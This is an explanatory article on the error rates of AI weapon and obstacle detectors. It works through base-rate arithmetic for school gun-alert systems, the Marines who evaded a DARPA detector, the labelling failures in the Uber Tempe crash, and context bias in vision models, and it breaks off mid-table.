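The share of alerts that are real depends on three numbers. The detection rate d is the share of views with a gun that raise an alert. The false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless views that raise one. The base rate b is the share of all views that contain a gun. Out of N views, bN contain a gun and produce dbN alerts, while the other (1 − b)N are harmless and produce f(1 − b)N alerts. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts cancels N and leaves

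share of alerts that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The share is the same as precision in the previous section's tests.

Take a detector that flags 99 per cent of guns and 1 per cent of harmless views, and give it a million views.

| Views with a gun | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
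|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is the same in every row and could fairly be called 99 per cent accurate in each. But accuracy is a poor measure when guns are rare. With ten guns in a million views, software that never raised an alert would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

Laboratory tests tend to resemble the top row. Most of the images in Dumitru and Spînu's test contained a weapon, which helped their detector reach a precision of 94.3 per cent. If each of those images held one weapon, the detector drew roughly 1,580 correct boxes and 95 false ones, which is one false box for every 23 images in the test. At that rate, a million corridor images containing a single weapon would produce more than 40,000 false boxes. The real number would be lower, because an empty corridor is easier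 than a test set with look-alikes in it, but precision would still be far below 94 per cent.

### A district's worth of frames

Baltimore County's system searches frames from 9,500 cameras, according to the inspector general. If it examined one frame per second from each camera for ten hours a day, it would process 342 million frames daily. The frame rate and hours are rough guesses, and the system may well run for more than ten hours a day, since the Kenwood alert came at 7:04 p.m.

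Even if the software wrongly flagged only one harmless frame in ten million, it would still raise about 34 false flags a day, or roughly one a week for each of the county's 165 schools. If a recognisable gun appeared on camera once a year, the district would get more than 6,000 false flags over 180 school days for one real one. For half of its flags to be real, the software could wrongly flag only one harmless frame in about 60 billion.

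Published error rates are much higher than one in ten million. *Real-time Weapon Detection in Videos* reports a false positive rate of 0.07 per cent, which would mean about 240,000 false flags a day across the county. Deployed systems need some way to reduce these, such as accepting only detections that persist over several frames. Errors also cluster, so the number of separate incidents could be far smaller than the number of wrong frames. If a boy holds a foil bag still for a minute, the detector may wrongly flag all 60 frames, but an operator would want only one alert.

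### What a score of 0.90 means in a corridor

The base rate also changes the meaning of the confidence score. This is easiest to see with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. In odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × (how often guns get this score / how often harmless things get it)

Suppose half the training examples were guns and half were other objects, and the scores were accurate probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.90 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a gun. The odds before seeing the score were 1 to 1, so the ratio in brackets must be 9, which means guns get this score nine times as often as other objects do.

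In the school, a gun appears in perhaps one view in a million, so the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999,999, or about 9 in a million. The detector's score is the same, but the probability of a gun has fallen from 90 per cent to about 0.0009 per cent. The change in the mixture subtracts the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, from the raw number z, so a z of 2.2 becomes −11.6. An even chance of a gun would require a score of about 0.999999.

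This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the harmless things in the school are as confusing as those in the training set. If the training set was full of phones and wallets in people's hands, most corridor views are much easier. Suppose only one harmless view in a thousand is as confusing as the training pictures, and the rest never score anywhere near 0.90. Harmless views would then score 0.90 a thousand times less often than first assumed, and the odds of a gun would rise to about 9 in 1,000. Outsiders can't calculate the odds for Gun Detect without knowing what Omnilert trained it on. Under either assumption, the Kenwood score was much weaker evidence of a gun than people would assume from "90 per cent".

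### What Baltimore County recorded

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police. If 4 per cent of initial flags reach the district and fewer than 1 per cent of those require notifying the police, then fewer than one initial flag in 2,500 does.

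The 96 per cent is a share of raw flags and the 1 per cent is a share of forwarded alerts, so multiplying them is valid only if the forwarded alerts are what remained of those same raw flags. A bigger worry is that the two figures may cover different periods. Matthews gives dates for the second figure but none for the first, and doesn't specify whether the 96 per cent covers only Baltimore County or all of Omnilert's customers. If the company filtered out 90 per cent of the county's flags in those two years, the bound would be one in 1,000. At 98 per cent it would be one in 5,000. "One in some thousands" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

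The software could produce these figures and still be right about nearly every frame. The Banner reports that district staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means 5,000, the software raised about 125,000 raw flags in two years, or about 350 per school day. At one frame a second from each camera, that is about one flag per million frames.

The students' lawsuit, citing the inspector general's report, alleges that more than 99 per cent of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. But the report counted alerts that did not require police notification. These included alerts for replica weapons, which the software had matched correctly, and for objects that deserved a closer look. The 99 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the alerts were mistakes.

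The figure also makes the software look better than it is, because it leaves out the flags that Omnilert's monitoring had already removed. Measured over raw flags, the share that did not need the police would be more than 99.96 per cent. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate in the sense of f, which is the share of harmless views that the software flags. If the estimate of one flag per million frames is roughly right, a reader who takes "99 per cent false" to mean that the software is wrong about 99 of every 100 frames is off by a factor of about a million.

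The 1 per cent figure matters most to the police. An officer who knew only that Omnilert had forwarded an alert should have estimated the chance of a real emergency at under 1 per cent. The chance is presumably much higher once the district's safety staff have validated an alert, but at Kenwood they had cancelled the alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, wants dispatchers to tell responding officers when a call began with an AI alert, and argues that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search. The district's numbers support both recommendations.

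### Choosing the threshold

An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the threshold. The next table shows what this might do in a district with 342 million frames a day and one visible gun a year. The detection rates and false alarm rates are invented, but both typically fall as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Chance of detecting the gun | Harmless frames flagged | False flags per day | Real flags |
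|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 342 | 1 in 65,000 |
| Medium | 80% | 1 in 10 million | 34 | 1 in 7,700 |
| High | 50% | 1 in 100 million | 3 | 1 in 1,200 |

At the high threshold, a flag is more than fifty times as likely to be real as at the low one, but the system misses the gun half the time. Which row is best depends on the cost of each error. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, an alert is worth raising whenever

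odds of a real threat > F / M

Suppose that a reviewer takes one minute to check a false flag and that the district would spend 100,000 minutes of review to avoid one miss. It should then accept any flag with better than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a real threat, which includes the average flag in every row. Reviewing 34 false flags a day would take about half an hour. Under those assumptions, a system can be a reasonable purchase even if nearly all its alerts are false.

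F is very large when a false alarm can end with armed officers ordering teenagers to their knees, so the odds needed to justify the response are much higher. It can be sensible to set a low threshold for asking a person to look at an image and a very high one for sending the police, provided that nobody confuses the two. How much the reviewers improve the odds depends partly on whether they make the same errors as the software, which a later section discusses.

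### Turning up the sensitivity

The clearest record of an operator moving the threshold comes from Evolv, a Massachusetts company whose walk-through scanners are in more than 800 US schools. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields, rather than video, to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry, but the same base-rate arithmetic applies to them as to cameras.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of exaggerating how well the scanners find weapons and ignore harmless items. One of its examples was a school in New York State where, in October 2022, someone brought in a seven-inch knife undetected and a student was stabbed with it. Officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 per cent, double the earlier rate according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also reports that the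 scanners had missed an off-duty police officer's gun but had sounded an alarm for a student's lunchbox. Evolv settled the case, so no court tested the allegations.

The FTC's announcement does not specify what the 50 per cent is a share of. It is probably the share of people walking through who set off the scanner without carrying a weapon, because if it were a share of alarms, half of the alarms would have found a weapon, which would be extraordinary for a school. At that rate, staff in a school of 1,000 students would stop 500 of them every morning, up from 250 before the change. If one student had a knife, the chance that any given alarm was for that student would be at most about 1 in 500.

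*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint against Evolv as saying that its scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that detected them better, false alarms removed much of the scanners' advantage over ordinary metal detectors. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff.

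Those staff are expensive. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that Utah's Granite School District pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on its scanners and $250,000 a year for the security staff who run them. Over the lease, the staff cost more than three times as much as the scanners. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reports that school systems there named dedicated staff as the biggest running cost of weapon detection, and that most of those without weapon detection gave staffing as their main reason. The study notes that no detection system it covers is 100 per cent accurate, so a person must check every alert.

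Granite's officials call the scanners an effective deterrent and say that fewer weapons have come onto campus since they arrived. If they are right, the scanners have lowered the base rate, which makes a larger share of alarms false. A high share of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that a system does no good.

### Subway riders and school binders

New York City tried Evolv scanners in the subway in 2024. Police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days and counted 118 false positives, or 4.29 per cent of scans, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They also recovered 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported. If every knife set off a scanner, 12 of 130 alarms were for weapons, or about 9 per cent.

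This is far better than one in 2,500, mostly because knives were common. About one scan in 230 found a knife, whereas a gun appears in a tiny share of school camera frames. The trial showed little about guns except that they were rare among the people scanned. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanners always caught it, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 430 false alarms for each gun. The police did not disclose how many riders refused a scan, and someone with a gun has an obvious reason to refuse.

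TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) describes a third kind of sensor, Wi-AI, which measures how people and the objects they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. Hempfield Area High School had been testing it near the entrances. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy and said the system was not close to that. CurvePoint, the developer, blamed environmental conditions and said the school was a test site, not an operational deployment.

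Even 95 per cent accuracy might have disappointed the school. If it meant that the sensor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would have had 50 false alarms every morning. That is 9,000 over 180 school days, while the number of real guns would probably be zero in most years.

### The cost of a miss

The miss alleged in the lawsuit over the Antioch High School shooting is the strongest argument against raising thresholds until the alarms stop. A lower threshold would have caught the handgun if it was in view and scored just below the existing one, but it would also have caused more false alarms on every ordinary day. If the gun was in a pocket or out of range until the first shot, no threshold would have helped. The suit's claims about camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility suggest that the image may have been the problem, in which case better cameras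 might have helped more than a lower threshold.

Alert records don't show how often such misses happen. Baltimore County can count the flags its software raised, but a gun that the software missed leaves no entry, and real guns are too rare for the few known cases to give a reliable rate. Schools have to stage tests instead, as one district did with Gun Detect in 2022. These tests need many repetitions, because even if staff walked past the cameras with a replica 20 times and the software flagged it every time, the software's true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

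## Why did a detector trained on people miss a moving cardboard box?

In one test, eight US Marines tried to reach a military robot without setting off its detector, and all eight succeeded. The policy analyst Paul Scharre describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The detector came from Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, meant to warn infantry squads of approaching people.

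For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the DARPA official Phil Root challenged them to touch the robot before it detected them. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole time. Another walked up behind a fir tree he had stripped.

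This is thin evidence. Reporters were repeating Scharre's retelling of Root's recollection, and it is unclear when the exercise took place. The press accounts describe what five of the eight Marines did, and mention no control, such as a Marine walking upright to the robot on the same day to show that the detector was working. Even if the eight attempts were independent, eight misses would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 31 per cent, and they may not have been independent, since at least four of the Marines went in pairs. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that this was an early prototype, and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a much harder environment. Scharre warned that the result did not reflect what such systems could do by 2023.

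Somersaulting 300 metres must have taken the two Marines several minutes. If it took ten minutes and the software checked one frame per second, it had 600 chances to detect them. With even a 1 per cent chance of detection in each frame, independent of the others, it would have missed them in every frame only about once in 400 attempts. Either the pair were out of range for most of the way or the detector gave them low scores in nearly every frame. Scharre's explanation is that the training data showed people walking, and the detector did not generalise to people who moved or looked different. The Marines also knew what it had trained on, which made the gap easy to find.

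### What the score measured

The public accounts do not describe the software's design, but the miss is what one would expect from a supervised detector. Its marked examples were Marines on foot. Training would have raised the scores of rectangles with features such as striding legs, an upright torso and a head above shoulders, and lowered the scores of everything else. A rectangle around the box contained flat cardboard and straight edges. If its raw number was −5, its confidence score was 1 / (1 + e^5), or about 0.007, which is too low to trigger an alert at any sensible threshold. A threshold of 0.005 would have caught this box, but it would also have flagged every other box, crate and bin that scored about the same.

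The score also left out the strangest thing about the box, which was that it moved. A detector that works frame by frame computes

s_t = σ(f(x_t))

where x_t is the frame at time t, f is the network and σ is the sigmoid. Each frame of the Marines' approach would have looked like an ordinary photograph of a box on the ground. The movement appears only when one compares frames, and the formula never does that. Shuffling the frames of the video would not change a single score.

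Training could not have corrected this, because the total penalty is a sum of terms that each compare the score for one rectangle in one frame with a human mark. No term compares where an object is now with where it was a second ago, so training did not push the network to represent the fact that boxes stay where people put them.

The real system may have used short clips instead of single frames. Root told Scharre that a walking human looks different from a standing one, which suggests that posture or gait mattered. But a clip-based detector trained to find walking people learns which movements distinguish walking from the rest of its footage. A box sliding along the ground has no gait, so it would probably score low too. A later section covers models that predict video and so learn which motions are plausible.

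### Three cheaper signals

A system doesn't need to understand boxes to notice this one. The oldest method is frame differencing, which subtracts each frame from the one before:

D = |I_t − I_(t−1)|

Here I is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255. Suppose a box 60 pixels wide and 40 pixels high has a brightness of 160, on a road with a brightness of 100, and moves three pixels to the right between frames. Most of the box overlaps its old position, so only a three-pixel strip at each end changes. Those strips contain 240 pixels, and each changes by 60, well above a cut-off of 25. If the Marines moved the box only 0.3 pixels per frame, the edge pixels would change by only about 18 and the system would miss the box. Engineers therefore often compare the current frame with one from several seconds earlier, or with a running average of the scene.

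Frame differencing reacts to anything that changes the picture, including branches, shadows, headlights and rain, but a person who stands still stops producing a signal. It also needs a camera that stays still, or software that corrects for the camera's movement. According to Business Insider, the Squad X robot sat in the middle of a traffic circle, so the method might have worked there.

Class-agnostic object detection looks for objects of any kind without naming them. One approach uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The software removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into clusters, each a possible object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ground-removal step is sensitive to its settings, gives noisy results and loses many smaller objects. Another approach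 trains an ordinary camera detector with a single category, "object", but the detector can still miss kinds of object that nobody marked in its training pictures. Either approach could catch the box even when it stopped moving, but would also report every bin, bench and parked car.

An engineer can also write a rule that combines class and motion, such as one that raises an alert if an object labelled "box" has travelled more than two metres with no person, vehicle or trolley beside it. This needs a detector with a category for boxes and a tracker, which is software that links detections of the same object across frames. The rule would wrongly flag a box blown along by the wind, or one whose carrier the detector had missed. It would not catch the somersaulting Marines, and the fir tree would need its own rule, so a set of such rules would be another denylist, but of events.

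The table shows what one would expect from each signal. Nobody has reported testing them on the Marines' tricks.

| Signal | Marines under the box | Somersaulting Marines | Marine behind the fir tree | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame differencing | Alert while they move | Alert | Alert, but hard to tell from a swaying tree | Branches, shadows, headlights |
| Class-agnostic detection | Alert, moving or not | Probably an alert | Probably an alert | Bins, benches, parked cars |
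| Rule that boxes do not travel | Alert, if the detector labels the box correctly | Miss | Miss | Boxes that people or wind move |

Flagging only moving objects would rule out most shadows and parked cars. That might have been enough in the traffic circle. In a school, it would still flag every student, ball and trolley, so the system would again need labels to identify which moving objects to ignore.

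### When the label decides the motion

Combining class with motion can also make things worse if the label is wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software labelled her.

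The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar did so 0.4 seconds later. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it predicted the object's path largely from that label. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The investigators found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as this woman was.

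The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (static) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between nowhere and along the left lane |
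| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Her direction of travel was easy to work out from her positions. An object that is at p₁ and then at p₂ a time Δt later has velocity (p₂ − p₁) / Δt, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a cardboard box. But after each change of label the software had only one position, so it could not calculate a velocity and relied on its assumptions about how objects with that label move. Even when it kept a label long enough to have several positions, its assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow lanes biased its prediction away from a path across the road.

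A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the software settled on "bicycle" and the left lane, would have left the car just enough room to stop. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact, travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. When the software finally predicted a collision, the car had about 22 metres left.

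The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber was relying on the human operator to step in, as the Baltimore schools relied on reviewers. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The labels only partly explain the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's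 movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash. The software labelled the woman correctly from about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This version included other changes, and Uber tested it on a crash it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how much the saved positions helped.

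### Predicting occupied space

Driving researchers have since tried to make avoiding an obstacle depend less on identifying it. In occupancy prediction, a network divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and predicts which ones contain something. The network usually labels each filled voxel too, but the car can steer around it whatever the label. *Foundation4D* (2026) does this with video from several cameras, and evaluates the predictions of filled space as well as the labels.

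The usual score for filled space is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of voxels the network correctly predicts as filled, FP the number it wrongly predicts as filled, and FN the number of filled voxels it misses. A related score, mIoU, averages the same ratio across classes, so a network that finds objects but misnames them can do well on IoU and badly on mIoU.

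A model can have a good IoU and still miss small obstacles. *RayOcc* (2026) uses a grid of 640,000 voxels, each half a metre wide, that covers 100 by 100 metres to a height of 8 metres. A half-metre cardboard box fills about one voxel. If 10,000 voxels in a scene are filled, missing the box changes the IoU by about a hundredth of a percentage point. *Foundation4D*'s public test uses voxels 0.2 metres wide, so the same box would fill about 16, but they would still be a tiny part of the total.

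The method is also limited by its training data. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *ProOOD* that occupancy networks often force unfamiliar objects into known categories, especially rare ones. In one of their examples, a network labelled clothing as a bicyclist. The wrong label would matter mainly if the car used it to predict movement, as Uber's did, instead of only avoiding the filled voxels. Their method compares each voxel with a typical example of each known category, which improved detection of unfamiliar objects by 19 points on one benchmark.

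Some of the best evidence about obstacles that aren't on a detector's list of targets comes from a related task, labelling every point in a lidar scan. Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on real roads. The software often labelled large objects as pedestrians or vehicles, and labelled one chair as "other vehicle" with high certainty. Such objects are a real hazard. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

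*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that includes cardboard boxes, contains 52 driving scenes recorded in clear weather, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. The software trained only on the scenes without unlisted objects. When the threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of the points on unlisted objects, the best method also flagged 32.66 per cent of the ordinary points.

That is worse than it sounds, because so few points lie on unlisted objects. Each test scan has about 308 of them on average. If each scan also has around 100,000 ordinary points, as is typical of scans that Nekrasov and colleagues made with a similar sensor, the software would flag about 33,000 points wrongly and 290 correctly. More than 99 per cent of the flagged points would be ordinary road, buildings and cars.

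A car should usually still avoid the box, because the lidar reflection from the cardboard shows that something is there even if the software calls it a vehicle. The tests also use single scans, so they leave out movement, which gave the Marines' box away. Yan and colleagues plan to add information over time and to extend their benchmark to occupancy.

Robotaxi collisions give some evidence from ordinary roads. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled about 1,200 vehicles to update their software. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025), the company knew of 16 collisions with chains, gates and other barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said that several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects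 that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, as quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*. A thin chain might hardly register in a grid of voxels, whereas a gate is large, so a car that hits one may have detected it and expected it to open. Waymo told the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), that an update released in November 2024 had made such collisions much less likely. The sixteen known collisions are few for a service that was giving more than 250,000 rides a week by the time of the recall, but the count doesn't include chains and gates that cars narrowly avoided.

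A security camera always films the same place, which makes its task easier than a car's in one respect. *InfraOcc* (2026) applies occupancy prediction to fixed roadside views and separates the permanent layout of a scene from the things that move through it. Most earlier methods used a grid that travelled with the car, so they could not keep a long-term record of which spaces are normally empty. With a fixed grid, a box or a stray dog crossing a traffic circle would fill normally empty voxels one after another, and the system could follow either without having a category for it.

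## Do recognition systems ignore context or rely on it too much?

A record of which spaces are normally empty is a kind of context. Supervised detectors learn a lot of context in the sense of what tends to appear together, such as keyboards near monitors and surfboards near the sea, because surroundings help them separate the marked boxes from everything else. Context can also mean a judgement about whether something is plausible or harmless in a particular place on a particular day. Training on labels does not require that judgement, so a detector can have almost none of this second kind of context. Many people believe that threat detectors have no context at all, and on this view the software at Kenwood registered a shape in a hand but not the football practice or the snack.

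### A clarinet on dress-up day

On 9 December 2025, a security camera at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, filmed a student with a clarinet. The district uses software from ZeroEyes to search school video for guns, and the alert brought police to the building within minutes. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding the man.

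Dispatchers then looked at the pictures again and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the boy in the band room, where students were hiding. The boy was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for the school's Christmas-themed dress-up day. His costume included a tactical vest, according to News 6's local television report *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*. He told the officer that he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet.

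ZeroEyes says that trained employees review every alert before it goes out. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad" and said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." The superintendent wrote to a parent that the system had worked as intended.

Nearly everything around the clarinet in that image suggested a threat. Companies usually train such systems on pictures that include people holding guns, and military clothing and a rifle stance presumably appear more often in those pictures than in ordinary school footage. A detector that had learned this would give a clarinet a higher score if the boy holding it wore camouflage instead of a T-shirt. Neither news report includes how much the clothing affected the software's score, and it may have mattered more to the human reviewer. At Kenwood, the inspector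 general attributed the alert to the hand's position and angle, which are also part of the object's context.

The explanation for the clothing was on the school calendar. Suppose one school attacker in five wears military gear, and on an ordinary day one harmless student in a thousand does. Seeing military gear then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.2 / 0.001, or 200. On a dress-up day when one harmless student in ten wears it, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.1, or 2. In this invented example, the date alone changes the multiplier a hundredfold.

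A boy dressed as a soldier is more likely than other boys to hold an object as if it were a rifle, so whatever explains his camouflage and vest also partly explains his stance. Multiplying three ratios together, as if the clues were independent, would overcount the evidence.

However, the dispatchers identified the clarinet by looking again before anyone had found the student, not by using the calendar. News 6 reports that they used the school's security cameras for this second look, so they may have had better pictures than the company's reviewer. A later section covers why reviewers tend to agree with the software.

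### Counting what appears together

Researchers measure the first kind of context by counting images. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use a score called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two kinds of object a and b,

NPMI(a, b) = ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−ln p(a, b))

where p(a) is the share of images that contain an a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often the two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance.

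Suppose that toasters appear in 1 per cent of images, microwaves in 2 per cent, and both in 0.1 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the images, or 20 out of 100,000. They actually appear together in 100 out of 100,000, five times as many. Dividing ln 5 (about 1.61) by −ln 0.001 (about 6.91) gives an NPMI of about 0.23.

The score is 1 for two objects that only ever appear together, 0 for two that are unrelated and −1 for two that never share an image. The division makes rare and common objects comparable. Two objects that always appear together share 100 times as many images as chance predicts if each is in 1 per cent of images, and a million times as many if each is in one image in a million, but the NPMI is 1 in both cases.

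Gairola and colleagues used 117,266 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, to calculate the score for every pair of its 80 object types. Toasters and microwaves scored high, toasters and cars scored low, and toasters and giraffes never appeared in the same image.

A network picks up these counts in training without being given them. The most direct evidence comes from *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026), which tested two models that answer questions about pictures in words. The researchers cut single objects out of photographs, placed them on plain grey and asked the models which of eight kinds of scene each object came from. The models were right 58.6 and 53.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The scores rose to about 85 per cent when any scene where that object had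 appeared in the dataset counted as correct. The models did best with objects found mostly in one kind of scene, as people do.

The models also picked the right scene for 42 and 31 per cent of the objects they could not name. A network can therefore associate a shape with a bathroom without identifying the object. It is therefore hard to defend the simple claim that such systems lack context.

### Ordinary objects in unusual company

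A network that has learned these associations may rely on them too much. To measure this, Gairola and colleagues divided COCO test photographs of each object type into two groups. The first group showed the object with things that typically appear with it, from the top fifth of its NPMI scores, and nothing from the bottom fifth. The second showed it with things from the bottom fifth and nothing from the top fifth. For example, a skateboard with a person would go in the first group and a skateboard with a cat in the second. The researchers then compared each system's score on the two groups.

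| System | What it does | Typical minus atypical, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Detects a fixed list of objects | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, larger version | Same | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detects whatever the operator types in | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | Learns from unlabelled pictures, with a simple classifier added | 8.6 |
| CLIP | Matches pictures with text, after 400 million examples | 9.5 |
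| OpenCLIP | Same, after 2 billion examples | 11.0 |

Every system did worse when the object appeared with things it isn't usually seen with, as did LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model from a fifth family. The rows use different kinds of scores, so a gap of 9.5 for a detector is not quite equivalent to a gap of 9.5 for CLIP. Part of each gap may also come from something other than context, because photographs of skateboards with cats could differ from the others in lighting, clutter or the size of the skateboard.

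More data did not close the gap. OpenCLIP trained on five times as many examples as CLIP, but its gap was slightly larger. This doesn't prove that extra data widens the gap, because the two training sets also differ in content. Comparing two versions of Co-DINO suggests that larger networks narrow the gap but don't close it.

STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated images, gives better control over the scenes. Each image shows a target object with zero to five companions, all typical or all atypical, and automated checks discarded images with missing or unwanted objects. The set also includes pairs that never occur together in COCO. A version of DINOv3 adjusted for the task scored about 92 on target objects with no companions, 88.6 with four typical companions, and 48.0 with four atypical ones. Co-DINO, a detector, fell much less, from 87.9 to 77.3, as atypical companions were added. Detectors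 have to draw a box around each object, which may make them rely more on the object's own pixels than a classifier that labels the whole picture.

The generated images could contain malformed objects that nobody would recognise, so the team asked people to list everything they could identify in an early version of the set. Participants named the target in 98.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared with objects it never accompanies in COCO. The adjusted DINOv3 fell from 98 to 67 per cent on the same comparison.

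The proposed remedy changes the training pictures. Engineers already paste extra objects into training images to make them more varied, usually choosing the objects at random. Gairola and colleagues instead choose them in proportion to

e^(3.5 A), where A = (1 − NPMI) / 2

so that unlikely companions appear more often. In a picture of a toaster, the microwave in the example above has an A of about 0.38 and a weight of about 3.8. A giraffe has an A of 1 and a weight of about 33, so the program would paste in a giraffe between eight and nine times as often as a microwave.

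For DINOv3, the full recipe cut the gap on real photographs from 5.5 to 3.9 points and removed a gap of 22.2 points on generated images, while overall accuracy rose slightly. Random pasting had already achieved most of this, leaving a gap of 4.1 points on the real photographs and none on the generated images, so choosing unlikely companions added little there. Co-DINO's gap on real photographs fell only from 9.2 points to between 8.5 and 8.8. The last stage of training also used some images from the same generator as the benchmark, which may have helped on the generated test.

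### Local evidence and scene prior

One piece of arithmetic explains both why context helps and why it misleads. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, separate the region of a picture that holds the object from the scene around it. If the look of an object does not depend on where it is, Bayes' rule combines the two as

odds given region and scene = odds given scene × (how often the object looks like this / how often other things do)

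The first term is the scene prior, a base rate for scenes of this kind, and the second is the local evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so a network can approximate the rule by adding one number for the scene to another for the object.

The table applies the rule to a detector trained on pictures in which a gun appeared in half of the shooting-range views and one in a thousand canteen views. The dim shape looks like a gun nine times as often as it looks like anything else, and the clear shape ten thousand times as often.

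| Scene | Odds of a gun before looking at the object | Dim shape | Clear shape |
|---|---|---|---|
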